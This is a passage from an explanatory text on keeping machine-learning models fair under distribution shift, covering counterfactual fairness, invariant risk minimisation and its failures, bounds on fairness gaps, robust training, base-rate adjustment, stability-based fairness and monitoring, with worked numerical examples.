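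In both experiments, the model's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary models, one that used race and one that didn't. This is less reassuring than it seems, because for the ordinary models the researchers measured how far the predictions were from those of the supposedly fair model, rather than how much they would change with a person's race.

The type of hidden cause matters too. Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers grades by 10 points and directly lowers exam scores by 5. Each extra point in grades adds one point to the exam score, so group 1 scores 15 points lower in total. Parents' help, equally common in both groups, raises grades and exam scores. In the data, each extra point in grades therefore seems to add 1.5 points to the exam score. An analyst who doesn't know about the parents' help will attribute the whole 15-point gap to grades and find no direct effect.

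The total effect of 15 points is still correct, so a model that removes all of it remains counterfactually fair. But a model designed to remove only the direct effect will remove nothing, even though the direct effect is 5 points. Both experiments considered only hidden causes of this kind, which link features to one another, and this may be why unfairness stayed low.

A hidden cause of both group membership and the features would do more harm. If group 1 scores 12 points lower, but 5 of those points come from where earlier generations settled, then group membership lowers each person's score by only 7 points. An analyst who leaves that history out of the graph will add 12 points, which is 5 too many.

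### Learning stable relations from several environments

Some researchers try to avoid drawing a graph by looking for relations that hold in every environment they have data from. An early method, invariant causal prediction, tests different subsets of the features and keeps those whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. It assumes that the recorded features are themselves the causal variables, which isn't true of the pixels in a photograph.

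Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a version for neural networks. Their simplest example has a cause $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in $X_2$ always has a variance of 1. The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. When $Y$ is predicted from its cause $X_1$ alone, the best weight stays at 1 in both environments.

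Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for a representation of the features for which the same final prediction rule is the best one in every environment. That problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model and $R^e(\Phi)$ is its average error in environment $e$. The second term penalizes the model if multiplying all its predictions by some number would reduce the error in that environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds relations that hold in all environments if the data are linear and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. They could not prove this for nonlinear models, which the method was meant for.

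In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show how the approximation can fail. They simplify an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues in which a model predicts a label from the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on colour and is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. A model trained with the approximate method relies on shape, as intended, and is wrong 25% of the time.

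Kamath and colleagues then changed the numbers so that shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% in training. The test errors, measured by half the average squared difference from a label of 1 or −1, were:

| Method | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Approximate IRM | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The approximate method used colour even more than ordinary training did. Rescaling its predictions could not improve them in either training environment, so they received no penalty. Kamath and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even with infinitely many training environments.

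Rosenfeld and colleagues found further limits, even with unlimited data from each environment. In their linear model, IRM succeeds only if there are more environments than unstable features, so with 20 unstable features a developer would need data from at least 21 hospitals. In the nonlinear case, they construct a model that nearly optimises the penalised objective but is wrong almost every time once the unstable relations reverse. They show that several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments, have the same weaknesses.

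Tests on realistic data were also discouraging. Kamath and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best specialised methods.

Recent papers have not settled the matter. *Moment Alignment* (2025) still treats ordinary training as the standard baseline, and cites a 2023 result that matching a model's gradients across environments doesn't guarantee low error in a new one. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe the version that penalises differences in error as more stable in practice than IRM. They add that researchers designed these methods mainly for classification and had not adapted them to fine-tuning language models that generate text.

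*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) is more optimistic, stating that any solution to the IRM problem recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. The proof relies on Arjovsky and colleagues' theory, whose guarantee covers only the linear case. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues' result implies that the training environments would have to cover nearly all the conditions in which the model might be used, which a developer with data from a few hospitals can't assume.

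Even a method that worked perfectly would protect only some fairness criteria. IRM selects features whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere, which is the outcome rule again. At the clinic, the risk of depression among bad sleepers was 30% before and after the night shifts began, so IRM would rightly keep sleep as a feature, but the false positive rate in group $b$ would rise from 24% to 33%.

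## Remedies that need no causal model

A hospital without a causal graph it trusts can still prepare for a shift in the data. It can calculate how much damage a shift of a given size could do, train its model to withstand a range of shifts, or adjust the model when data arrive from the new site. None of these methods requires a graph, but several rely on unstated causal assumptions.

### Limits on how far a gap can grow

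The earlier limit on the acceptance gap under covariate shift is a special case of a more general bound. Chen and colleagues ask the user to choose, for each group $g$, a measure $D_g$ of how far the group's data have moved and the largest value $B_g$ that it could plausibly reach. The fairness gap in the target is then at most

$$\max_T \text{Gap}(T) \quad \text{over all targets } T \text{ with } D_g(T) \le B_g \text{ for every } g.$$

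This is true by definition but usually hard to calculate. It becomes easier if the gap can grow by no more than $L_g$ for each unit of shift in group $g$:

$$\text{Gap}(\text{target}) \le \text{Gap}(\text{source}) + \sum_g L_g B_g.$$

For demographic parity under a prevalence shift, $B_g$ is the largest change in the group's base rate. With two groups, $L_g$ is the difference between the group's true and false positive rates. In the first prevalence-shift example, this gives a limit of 0.108, which equals the gap that opened.

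A hospital can use the formula before it has any target data. Suppose the veterans' pneumonia model had the same error rates for Black and White patients, and the hospital expected neither group's base rate to move by more than two percentage points. The gap in acceptance rates could then grow by at most $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.53$, or about two points.

This limit assumes that the base rates move in opposite directions. If both rose by two points, the acceptance gap would not change. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that the limit closely matched the actual change when the groups' acceptance rates moved apart and was too high when they moved together. The limit is also higher for models that separate positive from negative cases well, because their true and false positive rates differ more.

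Chen and colleagues also tested their limits on the census income data, using models with a range of thresholds for women and for men. When they moved a model from one state to another, the covariate-shift limit on the acceptance gap was useful for only some thresholds. When they applied a state's 2014 model to its 2018 data, the prevalence-shift limit was higher than the actual change but of the same order of magnitude. These tests were easier than real use, because the researchers had the target data and could calculate the size of each shift, which a hospital planning ahead would have to guess.

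### Training for the worst case

*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* presents a training method for developers who have the features and group memberships of people in the target but not their outcomes. The method treats training as a game in which one player chooses the model's predictions and the other chooses imaginary outcomes that make those predictions as bad as possible. The imaginary outcomes must still fit the source data, for example by reproducing the average income of borrowers who repaid. A penalty on the gap in true positive rates, calculated from the imaginary outcomes, encourages the model to satisfy equal opportunity.

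Without the fairness penalty, this game produces a model that makes less confident predictions about types of people who are rarer in the source than in the target. It multiplies the logarithm of the predicted odds by the ratio of a type's frequency in the source to its frequency in the target. If the model would otherwise predict a 90% chance of repayment for people who are ten times as common in the target as in the source, it predicts 55% instead.

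The researchers tested the method on four datasets of 452 to 6,167 people, applying three strengths of artificial covariate shift to each. Of the seven methods compared, it had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 cases, and in four of those 10 its error rate also matched or beat the best alternative's. On data about drug use, the gap was large under the weakest shift. The results there depended heavily on how accurately the method estimated how common each type of person was.

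Other methods don't need target data. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, try to protect a model against changes in how much weight each person in the training data gets. They take a model for the COMPAS data that an existing method has corrected to an acceptance gap of at most 0.02, and raise the gap to at least 0.2 by reweighting the defendants. The distribution of each feature looks almost the same after reweighting, so a court that checked for shifts one feature at a time could miss the change.

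The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights on individuals that make the current model most unfair, then trains a new model with a penalty for that unfairness. The final predictions come from a random mixture of these models. In the theory, the weights can take any values that add up to one, which leaves little room for useful predictions. If a model flags one person in group $a$ and doesn't flag one person in group $b$, putting all the weight on those two people creates a gap of 100 percentage points between the groups.

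Mandal and colleagues therefore tested the models on a narrower set of weights that stayed within a chosen percentage of their original values. But even small changes in weight can make the groups' rates unequal. Suppose a model flags half of each group and each person's weight can change by 20%. Giving 20% more weight to flagged people in $a$ and unflagged people in $b$, and 20% less to everyone else, changes the share flagged to 60% in $a$ and 40% in $b$, whatever features the model uses. Training can reduce this effect only by making people's chances of being flagged more alike, or by flagging nearly everyone or nearly no one.

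This probably explains much of the loss of accuracy. On four datasets of about 2,000 records each, the new method's fairness gaps generally grew more slowly than those of other methods as the weights varied more, but its accuracy on the original data fell by as much as 5% to 10%.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) considers changes in the sizes of groups. Such changes can break a fairness criterion unless it compares those same groups. Suppose a model flags 10% of younger women, 40% of older women, 20% of younger men and 30% of older men. If half of each sex is older, it flags 25% of women and 25% of men. If the older share rises to 80% in both sexes, it flags 34% of women and 28% of men. The paper's method, Shifty, is designed to guarantee fairness with high confidence after such changes, whether or not the developer knows the new group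 sizes.

### Adjusting a model to the new population

Asiaee and Aryan proved that demographic parity rarely survives a prevalence shift, and they offer an algorithm to restore it. The algorithm needs features and group memberships from the target, but no outcomes:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate.
2. Correct the scores for the change in base rates.
3. Set a threshold for each group so that the model flags the same share of every group, choosing the share with the lowest estimated error.

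The first step is possible because a prevalence shift leaves error rates unchanged. If a group's acceptance rate in the target is $\text{AR}_a'$, its new base rate is

$$p_a' = \frac{\text{AR}_a' - \text{FPR}_a}{\text{TPR}_a - \text{FPR}_a}.$$

In the first example of a prevalence shift, the model flagged 39.2% of group $b$ after the shift, which gives the correct base rate of $(0.392-0.2)/0.6 = 0.32$. Another way to estimate the base rate is to guess it, correct the scores, use their average as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. The second step, correcting the scores, multiplies each person's odds by the ratio of their group's new base-rate odds to its old ones. This turns a score of 0.8 into 0.653 and a score of 0.2 into 0.105.

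In one simulation, Asiaee and Aryan changed the base rates of two groups from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows the results in the target, with the second way of estimating base rates:

| Method | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New thresholds only | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
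| Full algorithm | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

The full algorithm did barely better than new thresholds alone, and the difference in acceptance gaps was well within the variation between runs. This is expected because correcting the scores doesn't change anyone's rank within their group, so a hospital can flag the top 20% of each group with or without the correction. The corrected scores are still useful for telling doctors the actual risk and for estimating the model's error rate.

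The adjustment restored demographic parity but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.03 to 0.15. Equalized odds would have held under this shift without the adjustment. A hospital should therefore decide which criterion matters before it adjusts anything.

The algorithm again worked well for its purpose on census income records with artificially shifted base rates. With base rates of 0.15 for one sex and 0.40 for the other, it reduced the acceptance gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

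In the simulation, about 500 people per group were enough to bring the acceptance gap below 0.05. Estimating the base rate of a rare outcome takes more data. With 500 patients and the pneumonia model's error rates, the formula above would estimate a base rate of 2.3% with a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

The base-rate estimate can also be badly wrong if the shift is of another kind. Suppose a covariate shift lowers the share of group $b$ with $X=1$ from 50% to 35%. The new base rate is 41%, but the formula gives 25%, and the algorithm would lower the score of people with $X=1$ from 0.8 to 0.57, although 0.8 was still correct. The new thresholds would still equalise acceptance rates, because setting them only requires counting people in the target.

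### Fairness defined as stability

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose that a model is fair if its behaviour stays the same when the make-up of the population changes. Let $\pi$ be the share of people in group 1. The share of the whole population that the model flags is

$$P(R=1) = \text{AR}_0 + \pi\,(\text{AR}_1 - \text{AR}_0).$$

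The overall acceptance rate is the same for every group mix $\pi$ exactly when the groups have equal acceptance rates, so stability is equivalent to demographic parity. If a model accepts 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as group 1 grows from none of the population to all of it, and this 40-point drop equals the demographic-parity gap.

Equal opportunity follows in the same way if the mix of groups changes only among people with $Y=1$. Individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions, corresponds to stability under small changes to a person's features.

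These equivalences connect ideas that researchers usually treat separately, but they don't make the criteria more durable. In the 80% and 40% example, the gap stays at 40 points whatever the sizes of the groups. The definition for demographic parity also assumes that the distribution of features and outcomes within each group stays fixed, so it doesn't protect against the shifts that break fairness criteria by changing that distribution.

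The approach is more useful to an organisation that also cares about the overall rate, such as a clinic with a limited number of appointments. Taturyan and colleagues train models on data with different group proportions and then mix their predictions. They limit the average squared distance between the overall rate $\Phi(\pi)$ and a target $t$:

$$E_\pi\big[(\Phi(\pi)-t)^2\big] = \text{Var}_\pi\big(\Phi(\pi)\big) + \big(E_\pi[\Phi(\pi)]-t\big)^2.$$

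The first term on the right is small when the groups have similar rates, and the second is small when the average rate is close to the target. An ordinary fairness constraint limits only the gap between the groups.

In tests on census income and COMPAS data, this method kept the overall rate closer to the target than any competing method did. It achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than two standard corrections on COMPAS, but lost more accuracy than they did when enforcing demographic parity on the census data.

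Taturyan and colleagues also trained models on people in California and tested them in 11 other states. Their method again stayed closest to the target, but its acceptance rate still varied with the share of white residents. They note that the theory assumes only the racial mix differs between states, when other things differ too.

### Monitoring, retraining and audits

An organisation can also wait for a problem to appear and then correct it. *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, so that a team doesn't have to retrain its model after every change. A decision tree first finds groups of people for whom the model is often wrong. If sex or race helps to define such a group, the system marks it as prone to unfairness. The system classifies a shift as harmful if more people fall into these groups than before,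 or if a fairness measure worsens by more than a set amount. After a harmful shift, it generates artificial examples similar to the affected people and retrains the model. Social scientists help to choose the sensitive attributes and the tolerances.

Hulcelle and colleagues designed the system for covariate shift and report that it preserved fairness on census and COMPAS data. Counting the people in each region requires no new outcomes, so the system can give an early warning. But the count would miss a concept shift, because the features don't change. The artificial examples wouldn't help then either, since they copy the old relation between features and outcomes.

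Checking error rates directly can reveal any kind of shift that changes them, but only after the outcomes are known. A child protection agency that uses a tool to predict foster placement within two years must wait two years to find out whether the predictions were right. If the agency audits the tool once a year, a change in error rates could go unnoticed for nearly three years.

Acceptance rates are available immediately, and New York City's yearly audits of hiring algorithms compare them across sex, race and ethnicity. After a concept shift, an audit could therefore give the same result as the year before, even if the tool had become much worse at identifying good candidates from one group.

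Retraining also has limits, since updating the veterans' pneumonia model did not close its racial gap. A team that wants to close such a gap has to measure it separately and correct for it.

### What each remedy requires

Knowing only the size of a shift gives weak protection. Taturyan and colleagues show this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a developer wants to allow for either one shrinking to 10% of the population, which requires a divergence of 0.37. A shift of the same size could instead keep the groups equal but change who is in them, so that a model that had flagged half of each group now flags 90% of one and 10% of the other. A guarantee that covers every shift of this size therefore has to allow for an 80-point gap in flagging rates, even though the change in group sizes alone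 would cause no gap.

Most of these methods therefore also assume that some part of the data stays fixed, and this is often a causal assumption. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* links its assumption to causal models in which no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome. Asiaee and Aryan assume that the "feature-generation process" is stable, and give the examples of symptoms among people with a disease and credit indicators among people who default. Stability is plausible for symptoms, because diseases cause them, but more doubtful for credit indicators. If low income causes default, a recession that lowers incomes will change the typical income of both people who default and people who repay.

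The table compares these remedies with the causal ones.

| Remedy | What the user must know or assume | What it offers if that is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the gap | The largest plausible size of the shift and, for the simple formulas, its kind | A maximum gap |
| Robust training for covariate shift | Target features and groups; the risk at given features is unchanged | Little or no gap under imagined worst-case outcomes, though the real gap may differ |
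| Robust training for reweighted data | How far the weights can vary | A gap within a set tolerance for all those weights |
| Adjustment for new base rates | Target features and groups; the features at a given outcome are unchanged | Nearly equal acceptance rates and corrected scores |
| Training for a stable overall rate | The data inside each group are unchanged | An overall acceptance rate near the target for a wide range of group sizes |
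| Monitoring | Recent outcomes, to check error rates | No protection in advance, but a chance to correct gaps large enough to detect |
| Choosing features with a causal graph | Which mechanisms differ | A criterion that transfers however much those mechanisms change |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | A fixed baseline decision, and records that explain past decisions | A criterion that survives changes in treatment rates |
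| Counterfactual fairness | How the sensitive attribute affects the features | A criterion that survives changes that leave those effects alone |

A bound on the fairness gap requires knowing how large the shift is, a causal graph requires knowing where it occurs, and an adjustment requires data from the target. The practical choice depends partly on timing. Before deployment, a hospital usually has no target data, so it must rely on a bound, a graph, or robust training that needs only source data. A few weeks after deployment, it can count how many people the model flags in each group and reset the thresholds if it wants demographic parity.

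A causal graph can also help set a lower upper limit on the acceptance gap. If a hospital has good reason to think that only base rates differ at the new site, it can calculate the limit from estimates of how much each group's base rate might change. Without that causal knowledge, it would also have to allow for changes in the symptoms that a disease produces, and the limit could be too high to be useful.
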